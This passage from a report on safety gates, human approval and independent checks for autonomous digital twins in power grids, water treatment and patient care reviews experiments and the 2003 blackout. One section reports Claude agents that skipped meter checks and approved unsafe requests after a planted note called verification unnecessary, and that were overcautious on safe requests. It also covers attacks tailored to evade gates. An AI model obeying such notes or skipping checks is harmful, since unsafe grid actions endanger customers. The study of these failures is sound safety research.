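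But residents on the hill should not have to wait a month for relief. The company could let the auditor tighten a limit at once, for example by withdrawing the daily hour of low pressure there, while only the panel could loosen one. If the auditor were wrong, the company would lose some water until the next meeting. This rule would not transfer directly to a dosing twin, because withholding a drug can harm a patient as much as giving too much. A clinician would have to make the interim decision in that case.

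Technical settings can also contain goals. The contractor's weights and the choice to report a company-wide average looked like routine tuning, but they determined how much low pressure the hill received. The company would need a list of such settings and a rule that nobody may change them without the panel's agreement, even if the change takes only seconds.

Emergencies are harder, because they force people to choose between goals within minutes. If a main bursts at 3 a.m. and leaves too little water for every district, a person has to decide who goes without, since the twin has no authority to relax its own limits. The panel can agree on an order of priority beforehand, with hospitals and dialysis patients at the top, and name the duty manager who may depart from it. That manager would decide at the time and justify the decision to the panel afterwards.

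## Can people catch a twin's mistakes in time?

Approval protects the public only if the person approving can recognise a bad action and refuse it before it does harm. People who favour approval think trained staff usually can, while those who favour enforced limits expect staff to act too late or approve out of habit.

### The time available

Some processes leave no time for a person to intervene. The table gives rough deadlines for five events, assuming that a pressure wave travels along a metal water main at about a kilometre a second and that the patient's glucose falls by 2 milligrams per decilitre a minute, which is rapid.

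| Event | Time available |
|---|---|
| Short circuit on a high-voltage line | About 0.1 seconds for a relay and circuit breaker to disconnect it |
| Faulty controller raising the voltage in Damare and colleagues' simulated microgrid | About 0.4 seconds before the voltage breaks its limit |
| Valve slamming shut on a water main | About 3 seconds before the surge reaches a pump 3 kilometres away |
| Glucose falling from 120 milligrams per decilitre | About 25 minutes to reach 70, the usual threshold for low blood sugar |
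| Too much chlorine leaving a waterworks | Often hours before it reaches a tap |

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) timed intensive care doctors as they assessed a simulated patient, chose doses of two drugs, read an AI recommendation and chose again. This took 5.4 minutes on average, without time pressure. At that pace, a person could deal with the falling glucose but not with the surge. The table also overstates how long people have to respond, because it counts from the start of the event, not from when someone notices it. The patient may be asleep, and nobody may look at the chlorine reading for an hour.

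People can have less time to refuse a twin's action than to repair its effects. A patient who notices falling glucose within 25 minutes can still eat sugar, long after the pump has delivered the insulin, but a burst water main has no equivalent remedy.

Congestion on a power grid leaves people more time to catch a mistake. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes an arrangement in which a dispatcher checks the network every five minutes and ideally sees trouble a few hours ahead. The dispatcher can accept the AI's recommendation, ask for more information or look for a different action.

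Operators have more time to check a plan hours ahead, but they know less about the conditions it will meet. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked operators at TenneT to think aloud as they worked. They found that time pressure rises as real time approaches, while the forecast becomes more certain.

### Ironies of automation

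In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automating a plant can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate because they think people are unreliable, and then rely on a person to take over when the automation fails. By then the operator is out of practice, because the automation has been doing the work. The situation is also likely to be unusual and to require more skill than normal operation.

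Bainbridge also doubted that people could watch for failures. Even a motivated person cannot keep close watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, or weighs them faster, the operator cannot check its decision by working it out again and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

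If a waterworks twin made a serious mistake once every two years and five crews shared the shifts, each crew would face one about once in ten years. Many operators would have no experience of the twin being wrong when they faced their first one.

Long experience with a reliable system also encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice and neglect evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. An operator who approves a bad chlorine dose makes an error of commission, while one who misses a burst main because the twin raised no alarm makes an error of omission. An approval gate cannot prevent the second kind of error because the operator has no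 proposal to reject.

In experiments for a doctoral thesis, Zelun Tony Zhang found that people over-rely on AI most when decisions are hard and after repeated use. The participants were lay people doing simple tasks, but anyone working with a deployed twin would routinely face hard decisions and use it repeatedly.

### Clinicians given wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

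Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how well the radiologists would have done unaided. Some of the gap must come from good suggestions helping them. Even so, wrong advice misled very experienced specialists more than half the time. Such mistakes also reach patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated heart-rhythm readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, in which clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases and patients received drugs they did not need in 10 per cent of cases.

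Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, found that doctors were much better at detecting unsafe recommendations. They put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure. The researchers wrote the AI's recommendations themselves and made two of the six unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses. After seeing each recommendation, the doctors said whether they would stop it if a machine were about to carry it out.

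They stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations. Counting the cases in which a doctor asked for a senior opinion instead, the figure was 92 per cent. But they also stopped 29 per cent of the safe ones, which matters more as unsafe advice becomes rarer. If *u* is the share of recommendations that are unsafe, the share of refusals that are justified is

0.83*u* ÷ (0.83*u* + 0.29(1 − *u*))

In the experiment, a third of the recommendations were unsafe, so 59 per cent of refusals were justified. If a twin used in practice gave unsafe advice once in 100 times and doctors behaved the same way, about 3 per cent of refusals would be justified. A hospital that saw its doctors refusing safe advice in 97 out of 100 refusals might press them to refuse less often. Refusing safe advice need not hurt the patient, because the doctor's own dose may be just as good, but it removes the benefit of the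 twin.

These doctors did much better than the radiologists because they had chosen their own doses before seeing the AI's, had no time pressure, and knew that nobody had yet tested the system on patients in advance of treatment. The errors were also deliberately extreme. A fixed cap on the dose would have caught many of the overdoses, so the experiment provides little evidence about the mistakes for which a human check matters most, those within the limits but still wrong for the patient.

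Nagendran and colleagues used the same experiment to test whether explanations helped. The screen showed four kinds of explanation at once, including the patient data that had most influenced the recommendation and the predicted effect on the risk of death. Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors. These doctors looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, but nearly all the extra looks went to the recommendation itself. They looked at the explanations an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also didn't go back to the chart or the monitor more often when the advice was unsafe.

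The doctors most likely noticed that the AI's dose was far from their own. The sample was too small to rule out a benefit from explanations, and the doctors' opinions cannot make up for that. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of each kind of explanation were unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

### Operators in an alarm flood

There is less evidence from control rooms. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment here, which used a simulated formaldehyde plant and analysed data from 87 participants. Most were chemical engineering students, and the average age was 25. Four groups had increasing amounts of support. The first had only basic alarms and paper procedures. The second had alarms sorted by priority, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth also had an AI that detected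 faults early, explained their consequences and listed recovery steps.

In two scenarios with few alarms, participants with the AI reacted and recovered faster than those who had everything except the AI. The third scenario had a flood of alarms. A cooling system had failed, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while an imaginary field crew repaired the system. In this scenario, prioritising the alarms reduced errors, but adding the AI made no significant difference.

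Amazu and colleagues also fitted two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success in the flood.

| Support | Estimate from a Bayesian network | Estimate from logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Basic alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Prioritised alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures and AI | 31% | 45% |

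The group with basic alarms came last in both models, but the AI group did well in one and badly in the other. Even the evidence that prioritising alarms helps is only suggestive, because it comes from one of 31 statistical tests on the same two groups. How quickly participants took manual control had no detectable connection with failure, so a quick reaction did not make up for a poor understanding of the fault.

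Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) describe a related experiment with 47 participants in the same simulator in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. The AI improved participants' performance and reduced their workload. Their grasp of the situation also improved according to the abstract, but may have suffered according to the introduction, where Abbas and colleagues also warn of over-reliance. Both experiments show how well people cope with a failing plant. Neither gave participants deliberately wrong advice, so they don't show whether people would notice that the AI was failing.

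Research on working grid operators has the same gap. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, studied all eight senior operators who use GridOptions at TenneT. Every operator finished the set tasks, some with help, and trust averaged 69 out of 100. Three also rated the tool 92 out of 100 for usability and zero for workload. But the sessions never included a poor suggestion from the AI, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, so the study doesn't show whether operators would catch one.

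Their study received funding from AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's report to the European Commission for the year to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios and protocols for measuring operators' trust and workload, but reports no results from trials of whether operators catch errors. In an earlier American study, *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tried an AI adviser for equipment failures on the grid with a single pilot participant.

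### When a person improves the result

People and machines can also do better together. Abbas and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues in which a support system for nuclear plants cut both errors and decision time by 25 per cent among 32 graduate students. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) studied 32 professional pilots deciding where to divert a flight, using two kinds of support: recommendations and a continuous supply of relevant information. The continuous support helped pilots think beyond the system's limits, and they decided faster when they had both.

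In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that these losses occur because people seldom have a reliable sign of when to overrule the AI, so they reject good advice along with bad.

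These findings support dividing the work between the operator and the twin according to the information each has. Operators will probably make a twin's power-flow calculation worse if they recheck it by eye, but they may improve the plan if they know that a crew will be in the substation.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on a person to check an algorithm's output. The research mostly suggests that people cannot do this reliably. Green thinks the policies therefore provide false reassurance and make it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system, because officials can answer objections by pointing to the person in charge. When the system fails, that person becomes the moral crumple zone and takes the blame.

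A regulator might refuse to let a chlorine twin run alone because it proposes unsafe doses ten times as often as the regulator would tolerate, but allow it once the company adds a step in which operators approve the doses. If the operators stop 83 per cent of the unsafe doses, as the doctors did, the other 17 per cent get through, and the town receives unsafe doses at 1.7 times the tolerable rate. The town would not have faced this risk without the approval step, because the regulator would not have allowed the twin.

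An imperfect check is still worth having if the regulator would have accepted the twin without it. Stopping 83 per cent of unsafe doses cuts their number almost sixfold, and no software gate catches everything either. But this does not rebut Green's point about systems that regulators accept only because of the check.

Another reply is that much of Green's evidence concerns courts and welfare offices, where nobody may ever learn whether a particular decision was right. A grid operator has independent instruments and sees the effect of a switching action within seconds. Operators therefore have a better chance of learning when to distrust a twin, although they see the effect of an action too late to refuse it. The mammogram results also suggest that technical expertise does not remove the problem.

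Green would keep people in these decisions, but he would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. Supporters of approval could accept this burden of proof, but for most twins they do not yet have the evidence to meet it.

### What helped, and what only seemed to

Experience helped the radiologists, but not enough. In intensive care, junior doctors caught about as many unsafe recommendations as senior doctors when requests for help counted as catches. This was partly because juniors asked for a second opinion in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for seniors. Access to a colleague may make up for some lack of experience. But Festor and colleagues assumed that a senior doctor who was consulted would reject the unsafe dose, and there may be nobody to ask on a night shift.

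All 38 doctors had authority to refuse. In one unsafe case each, the nurse tried up to three times to persuade them to let the machine proceed, and only two, both juniors, gave way. This pressure was mild. A nurse with a script is much easier to resist than a manager who complains about the cost of every refusal, and no experiment here tested pressure from a manager.

None of them varied the time allowed either, although *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports wide concern that hurried and overworked clinicians rely on AI too much. The case for independent information rests mainly on logic. An operator who relies on the twin's own state estimate shares its errors, as a software gate does. A separate meter gives the operator a chance to notice them, but the doctors' failure to look back at the chart suggests that people may not use it.

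The evidence that explanations help is weaker than their popularity suggests. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that explanations made clinicians reflect longer when they disagreed with the model, but it also cites evidence that explanations can create false confidence. GridOptions is based on an approach meant to avoid this by giving people evidence for and against several options. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested that approach and found no significant improvement in decisions. Participants made little use of the evidence, though professional grid operators might use it more.

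### A trial for twins

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, criticises the field for depending on lay participants and unrealistic systems. To settle whether people can catch a twin's mistakes in time, a trial would need working operators, a realistic simulator and deliberately introduced mistakes. It would also need human approvers. Mylonas and colleagues used a program instead when they tested their approval gate.

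Operators would work under one of three arrangements: approval of every action, enforced limits with no approval, or both. Researchers would count the harmful actions that reached the simulated grid and the useful actions that operators or limits blocked, and measure how long each mistake took to correct. Some of the planted mistakes should break a limit, while others should stay within every limit but still be wrong, such as a switching plan that ignores a maintenance crew.

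Tjhay and colleagues have already built software that could produce another kind of mistake for the trial. It deletes or distorts measurements before they reach the AI, for half an hour on average, without changing the simulated grid. Half the operators could see only the distorted data, and half could also see a separate meter, which would directly test how much independent information helps. Some sessions should include an alarm flood, and the trial should last for months so that operators get used to the twin and fall out of practice.

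The main obstacle to a trial is the size it would need. By a standard calculation, distinguishing operators who catch 80 per cent of mistakes from those who catch 90 per cent would take about 200 mistakes in each group. If one proposal in 50 is wrong, each group would need 10,000 proposals. To test a single arrangement, TenneT's eight operators would have to judge 1,250 proposals each, which would take each of them more than 110 hours at the doctors' pace. They would actually need to judge more, because repeated answers from the same person are not independent. Planting more mistakes would shorten the trial but would also make the operators more watchful.

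Several grid companies could share the work by planting mistakes during ordinary shifts. The twin would occasionally display a bad proposal, and the gate would block it even if an operator approved it. The dispute could be settled by measuring how often operators stopped mistakes within the limits, because limits alone let all of those through. If operators stopped most of them, approval would be worth the time it takes for decisions slow enough to allow it. If they stopped few, a company could not count on approval to make up for weak limits.

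## Do the limits hold when the twin is wrong about the world?

A gate can fail even if its code is correct and every command passes through it. If it relies on the same faulty data as the twin, it can approve a harmful action for the same reason the twin proposed it. Xia calls this a shared-evidence failure.

Suppose the feeder twin wants to raise the export cap. Grid engineers often express voltage as a fraction of its nominal value, and here the limit is 1.050, or 5 per cent above nominal. The twin estimates that the voltage at the far end of the line is 1.035 and predicts that the higher cap will add 0.010. The gate calculates

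1.035 + 0.010 = 1.045

and approves the change. But a separate meter at the far end, which neither the twin nor the gate consults, reads 1.044. If the meter is right, the real result will be

1.044 + 0.010 = 1.054

which breaks the limit. The gate's approval is no evidence that the estimate is right, because the gate would have calculated 1.045 whatever the real voltage was. A second gate using the same data would also approve.

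A safety margin of 0.005 would still let this request through. A margin large enough to stop it would also stop many harmless requests, and engineers have to choose the margin before they know the size of the error.

### TwinGridShield with a faulty model

Rafy's TwinGridShield, which simulates each command before releasing it, let no unsafe command through as long as its model matched the test grid. Rafy then changed the grid without updating the model. In one set of trials, the load at each junction differed from the model's figure by a random amount. In another, every line could carry less power than in the model.

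| Largest load error, or shortfall in line ratings | Unsafe commands released, wrong loads | Unsafe commands released, wrong ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Wrong line ratings did more damage than wrong loads because the rating errors all went in the same direction, whereas random load errors partly cancel where several loads share a line. A heatwave could cause such rating errors, since hot lines can safely carry less power. The gate blocked no safe commands at any level of error, so its refusals would not have warned an operator that the twin was wrong.

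Rafy suggests adding margins to the line ratings and checking how old the measurements are, but accepts that a stricter gate would block more safe commands. The percentages show how sensitive the gate is to its model. Rafy assigned the line ratings for the experiment, so the percentages are not failure rates for a real grid.

### A gate with independent meters

Xia tested a remedy on a simulated feeder with 123 junctions and 26 solar systems. One simulation stood in for the real feeder. A separate twin, built from records and noisy measurements, represented what the operator could see. A hidden evaluator used the first simulation to judge whether each action was safe.

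In each of 1,654 cases, two to five solar systems sent requests to export more power. Xia chose the amounts so that the highest voltage would be just above or just below the limit, which made the test much harder than normal operation. The ordinary gate simulated each request in the twin and ran standard statistical tests for bad data. When the data were correct, it approved 3 per cent of the unsafe requests and refused 3 per cent of the safe ones.

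Xia then corrupted the readings that the solar systems send to the operator. The independent gate could also read customers' smart meters, which report through a separate channel.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, corrupted data | Safe requests refused, correct data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 3% |
| Ordinary, with a 0.5% margin | 71% | 51% |
| Ordinary, with a 1% margin | 22% | 100% |
| Takes a second reading from the same source and compares it with the estimate | 94% | 3% |
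| Compares independent meters with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Recalculates the result from independent meters | 3.2% | 21% |
| Recalculates the result, then tries part of the action | 3.1% | 22% |

Stricter margins reduced unsafe approvals only by refusing most or all of the safe requests. The independent gate did far better, but its 22 per cent refusal rate is still high. Every safe request in the test was within 1 per cent of the limit, and the refusals were concentrated among the closest. Without the trial step, the gate refused 56 per cent of safe requests within 0.25 per cent of the limit but only 1 per cent of those more than 0.75 per cent away. An operator could therefore reserve the extra check for requests that the twin predicts will come close to the limit.

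The gate also has to do more than compare the estimate with the meter reading. Suppose the estimate is 1.039 and a meter reads 1.043. Ordinary meter error could explain the difference, so a simple comparison would raise no alarm. Xia's gate adds the predicted rise of 0.010 to the meter reading, gets 1.053, and rejects the action. It can check whether the voltage will stay below 1.050 without determining whether the whole estimate is sound.

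A utility might instead feed the meter readings into its state estimator, which weighs them against the corrupted readings. In Xia's tests, this typically removed only about a sixth of the error. In the first example, the estimate would move from 1.035 to about 1.036, and the gate would still approve the request. When Xia adjusted both methods to refuse similar shares of safe requests, the estimator approved 32 per cent of the unsafe ones, compared with 8 per cent for the direct check. Giving the solar systems' readings much less weight nearly closed this gap, but the operator would have to know beforehand which source to distrust.

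Xia's gate reads only four meters for each request, at the places where the action should raise the voltage most. Which places these are depends mainly on the action and the network records. If the gate instead chose the places where the twin predicted the highest voltages, false data could make the most dangerous place look harmless and keep it off the list. When Xia ranked places by predicted voltage, unsafe approvals rose from 3.2 to 15 per cent. Going from one meter to sixteen reduced unsafe approvals from 19 to 0.2 per cent but increased refusals of safe requests from 11 to 37 per cent, because every extra meter is another chance for a measurement error to block a request.

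An independent reading of the present voltage is not enough if the twin also predicts the wrong rise, perhaps because a cable is thinner than the records show. The gate therefore carries out a quarter or half of the request first and measures the change. Suppose a meter reads 1.036 and the full request should add 0.010. Half of it should take the reading to 1.041. If the meter shows 1.044 instead, the half step added 0.008, so the full request would add about 0.016 and take the voltage to 1.052. That is above the limit, so the gate stops at the half step. A meter that always reads slightly high does not distort the measured rise, because the same error affects both readings. The trial step must also be safe, so Xia chooses a size that should keep the voltage within the limit even if the feeder responds 50% more strongly than predicted.

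### Failures that remained

Errors in the network records were the hardest to catch. A feeder can carry power on three conductors, called phases, each with its own voltage. If the records put a solar system on the wrong phase, the twin predicts the voltage rise on the wrong conductor. The same records list the phase of each smart meter, so the gate may also assign its supposedly independent reading to the wrong phase. In these cases, the ordinary gate approved 42 per cent of unsafe requests and the independent gate approved 12 per cent. Most of the independent gate's mistakes followed a quarter-size trial, whose effect was hard to distinguish from measurement noise.

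Attacks designed for a particular gate also did better than general ones. One made the independent gate approve 87 per cent of unsafe requests because the predicted rise still depended on the corrupted source. Xia changed the gate to calculate the rise from the operator's own settings, and the best attack on the revised gate then got 20 per cent through. The same kind of attack got 78 per cent past the estimator with the extra meters.

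All these results come from simulated snapshots of one feeder. Smart meters also take minutes to return a reading on request, which is fast enough for an export cap that changes every 15 minutes but too slow for a microgrid controller that acts every 3.2 milliseconds.

### Agents that can check for themselves

Xia also asked whether language-model agents would need an enforced gate if they could read the meters themselves. Three Claude models, made by Anthropic, received requests and tools, including the state estimator, the twin and the smart meters. They read the meters in 89 to 100 per cent of cases without being told to. Across 174 unsafe requests with corrupted data, none of their decisions broke the voltage limit. A simple program that trusted the estimate carried out every one of those unsafe requests.

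However, when Xia added a note stating that verification was unnecessary, the smallest model, Haiku, approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet, the mid-sized model, approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, and the largest, Opus, approved none. Wrong phase records led to five more violations across the three models. The independent gate would have stopped seven of these eight violations and caused no new ones. The agents were also overly cautious. With correct data, they released 68 to 76 per cent of the power that was safe to release, while the simple program behind the independent gate released 96 per cent.

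In a further experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate as a tool. Haiku used it in 93 per cent of cases and Sonnet in all of them. Making the gate compulsory did not reduce violations. Haiku committed 10 when use was voluntary and 12 when it was compulsory, while Sonnet committed 11 and 14. Nearly all were requests that the gate had wrongly approved. For a program that never used the gate, making it compulsory prevented all 72 violations but also blocked all the useful work. An operator therefore has reason to make the gate compulsory if an agent might not always use it, but doing so does not correct the gate's mistakes.

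### The state estimator in the 2003 blackout

A state estimate can also go wrong without an attacker. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. *August 14th Blackout*, the April 2004 final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, describes how MISO, which oversaw grid reliability in much of the Midwest, lost its early warnings that afternoon.

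At about 12:15, MISO's state estimator produced a solution that disagreed too much with the measurements. It was treating an out-of-service transmission line as working because nobody had yet linked the line's status to the estimator. An analyst corrected the status and had a good solution by 13:00. While investigating, the analyst had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

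Staff discovered this at about 14:40, but the estimator failed again. A second line had tripped after touching a tree, and its status was not linked either. At 15:09, an operator mistakenly told the engineer that this line was in service. The engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to make the model fit before the operator phoned PJM, the neighbouring body responsible for the line, and learned that it had tripped. The estimator was fully working again at 16:04, about two minutes before the outages began to cascade.

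According to the Task Force, losing the second line had no significant electrical effect on the part of Ohio where the crisis was developing. It mattered because it disabled the estimator, so MISO could not see how precarious the grid there had become. Separately, alarms at the local utility, FirstEnergy, failed without notice at about 14:14, and for more than an hour nobody in its control room realised that the computer systems were not working properly. The operators used outdated information to discount reports from other people, much as corrupted readings outweighed accurate ones in Xia's estimator.

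MISO's software at least showed that something was wrong, and a phone call supplied the independent evidence. A gate connected to that estimator should have blocked actions until the estimator had a valid, recent solution. This would have kept a twin from acting on an incorrect model of the grid, but it would also have made the twin unavailable for much of the afternoon, so the operators would have needed a way to work without it.

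### Detecting that a twin is no longer valid

The twin can help detect trouble earlier by estimating its own uncertainty. If it predicts a peak of 250 volts but the likely range extends to 252.5, the gate can check the higher figure. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* warns that different methods of estimating uncertainty measure different things. Engineers can train several models and compare their predictions, which shows where the models lack data but not how much the voltage varies. Conformal prediction instead sets the range from past errors. For example, if 95 per cent of past forecasts were within 2 volts of the measured voltage, it adds 2 volts on either side of the next forecast. This range is reliable only if future conditions resemble past ones.

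Engineers can also track the divergence between the twin and the real system. Mertens and Denil (2025), in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, demonstrated this with a gantry crane of the kind used in ports. One of their measures is the root mean square error

√[((P₁ − D₁)² + … + (Pₙ − Dₙ)²) ÷ *n*]

where each P is a prediction, each D is the matching measurement and *n* is the number of pairs. If four voltage forecasts are wrong by 1, 1, 1 and 5 volts, the result is about 2.6. The ordinary average is 2, so this measure gives more weight to the large error. An earlier method that Mertens and Denil review, tested on a small laboratory manufacturing system, has two thresholds for the divergence, one for a warning and one for a failure.

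Engineers still have to decide how much error is dangerous. The review of real-time twins finds no principled way to choose a single threshold, because a model's prediction error may be only weakly related to how well it controls the system. Monitoring also covers only the conditions that occur, so accurate forecasts all winter are poor evidence that the twin will be accurate on a bright July afternoon. Methods that add up small errors over time can distinguish a lasting change from a brief disturbance, but they may detect gradual wear late.

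Measurements need an expiry time. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives the example of a spacecraft whose twin extrapolates between radio messages. The paper requires the delay in receiving data to be no longer than the period for which the extrapolation is valid. On the feeder, a ten-minute-old voltage reading may be good enough under a clear sky but badly out of date when clouds are passing, so the expiry time should depend on the weather.

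When a twin fails one of these tests, something else has to take over. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026), which concerns mobile phone networks, proposes returning to the action that has performed best so far. This assumes that the twin was initially accurate and that the best action changes slowly. On the feeder, an export cap that worked well on a cloudy morning could be dangerous by noon. *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026) calls for a simple, independent fallback, validated in advance, that aims for safety or minimum service instead of the best performance.

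Engineers also need to control how a twin updates its model after errors. *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* would suspend updates when data are insufficient or uncertainty is high. The review also describes keeping the old model in control while an updated copy is tested on new data. But both monitoring and updates rely on incoming measurements. If those measurements are false, the twin may match them perfectly, and if it keeps learning, it may adjust its model to fit them. Monitoring can reveal worn equipment or a changed network, but it cannot replace evidence from outside the twin's usual sources.

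### Independent checks for water and patients

The obvious independent check on a waterworks' chlorine analyser is a sample taken by hand. *Method 334.0* (Wendelken, Losh and Fair, 2009) sets out the US Environmental Protection Agency's procedure. Staff collect water as close as possible to the point where it enters the analyser and test it by an approved laboratory or field method. They check that method with a reference solution from a different source than the one used for calibration, or at least from a different batch.

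These precautions matter because two instruments can share a fault. Some analysers use the same colour-changing chemical as the hand test, and Wendelken and colleagues warn that both are subject to the same interference. The waterworks requires two of its three analysers to be working, but this gives little protection if all three use the same faulty batch of the chemical. Even a sound check is imprecise. The procedure allows calibration points to be up to 15 per cent out, so a sample containing 1.6 milligrams per litre could read as about 1.4, below the twin's limit of 1.5.

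Nobody could take a sample by hand before every change of dose, so this check is better suited to deciding whether to trust the analyser for the next few days. To verify a claim about the water at the nearest tap, the company would need another analyser near that tap. It could also run a trial action, but if water takes three hours to reach the tap, the gate has to wait three hours for the result. NHMRC's *Chlorination as an example of a critical control point*, part of Australia's drinking-water guidelines, lists options for when chlorination misses its limits, including verifying the monitoring, taking more samples, using backup equipment and shutting down automatically.

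Two bedside devices of the same type can make the same error because of something about the patient. A pulse oximeter shines light through a fingertip to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five models that England's health service had supplied for use at home. They compared 11,018 readings from 903 intensive care patients with measurements of arterial blood taken at the same time. On average, the oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin than for those with lighter skin.

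This small difference had a large effect near the threshold for treatment. When a patient's true oxygen saturation was 92 per cent or lower, the oximeters, depending on the model, read above 94 per cent in 7.6 to 62.2 per cent of cases for darker skin and 1.2 to 26.9 per cent for lighter skin. These figures do not apply to the hospital's own monitors, which Martin and colleagues did not test.

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, cites ventilators that adjust oxygen based on pulse oximeter readings as an example of closed-loop control. If the reading were too high, such a ventilator could give too little oxygen, and a gate using the same reading would not detect the error. A second oximeter might have the same bias. An arterial blood test provides an independent check because it uses a different method, but someone has to draw the blood, so it can only be done occasionally.

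The FDA's guidance warns that a sensor accurate enough to use on its own may not be accurate enough inside a closed loop. It also asks manufacturers to identify cases in which clinicians would normally assess the whole patient but the device will use a single measurement. A nurse who sees that a patient is struggling to breathe has evidence that the oximeter doesn't provide. For an insulin pump, a fingertip blood test can provide a separate check on the glucose sensor.

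### A field test

Xia proposes longer simulations, larger feeders and tests with real solar inverters as the next steps. After those, a utility could compare the gates on working feeders without endangering customers by setting the gates' voltage limit below the legal one. If the legal limit is 1.050, the test limit might be 1.030. The utility would still carry out requests that took the voltage to 1.035, but researchers would count them as unsafe. They would then know the real result of every request, including those a gate would have refused.

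Researchers would measure the true voltages with accurate recorders along the feeder and keep those readings from all the gates. They would put old readings, records listing the wrong phase, and false measurements into the gates' copies of the data, but leave the utility's own controls alone. The comparison should include the ordinary gate, the same gate with a margin, an estimator that uses the extra meters, and Xia's independent gate.

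Researchers would need to test a gate on about 300 unsafe requests, and see it approve none, to show with 95 per cent confidence that it approves fewer than 1 per cent of such requests. The requests should come from many feeders and seasons, since 300 from one sunny afternoon could all share the same error.

The trial should also measure how often the data are wrong in normal service, which Xia's experiment could not measure. At Xia's rates, if half of 10,000 requests near the limit were safe, the independent gate would refuse about 950 more safe requests than the ordinary one. It would prevent about five more violations if one request in 1,000 came with data as misleading as Xia's, and about 230 more if one in 20 did. A utility might accept 950 extra refusals to prevent five violations when a mistake could black out a hospital, but not when the only danger is a slightly high voltage for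 a few minutes.

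## What automatic control has done in power grids and water systems

Most of the evidence on gates, shields and human approvers comes from simulators, but some automatic systems already run real equipment. Software at waterworks in South Korea sets chemical doses without operator intervention, and power grids have depended on automatic devices for decades.

### Treatment plants

K-water, South Korea's public water company, completed a pilot of automatic operation at its Hwaseong water treatment plant in April 2022. According to *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), the software recalculates its settings every one to five minutes and covers eight processes, from the intake valves to the ozone treatment.

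One of these processes is dosing coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together and settle. Operators used to test the water in a laboratory, compare the result with a reference table and set the dose by judgement. They needed more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change. The software reads the water's temperature, acidity, cloudiness and electrical conductivity, and classifies the water as one of ten types, such as heavy rainfall or excessive algae. It then predicts the right dose, sets it, and corrects it as new readings arrive.

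K-water also has what it calls a digital twin at Hwaseong, a 3D model that staff use to monitor equipment and keep maintenance records. It does not control the plant, and K-water plans to turn it into a decision-support tool. The dosing software is closer to an autonomous twin, because its models take in live data and their output changes how the plant runs.

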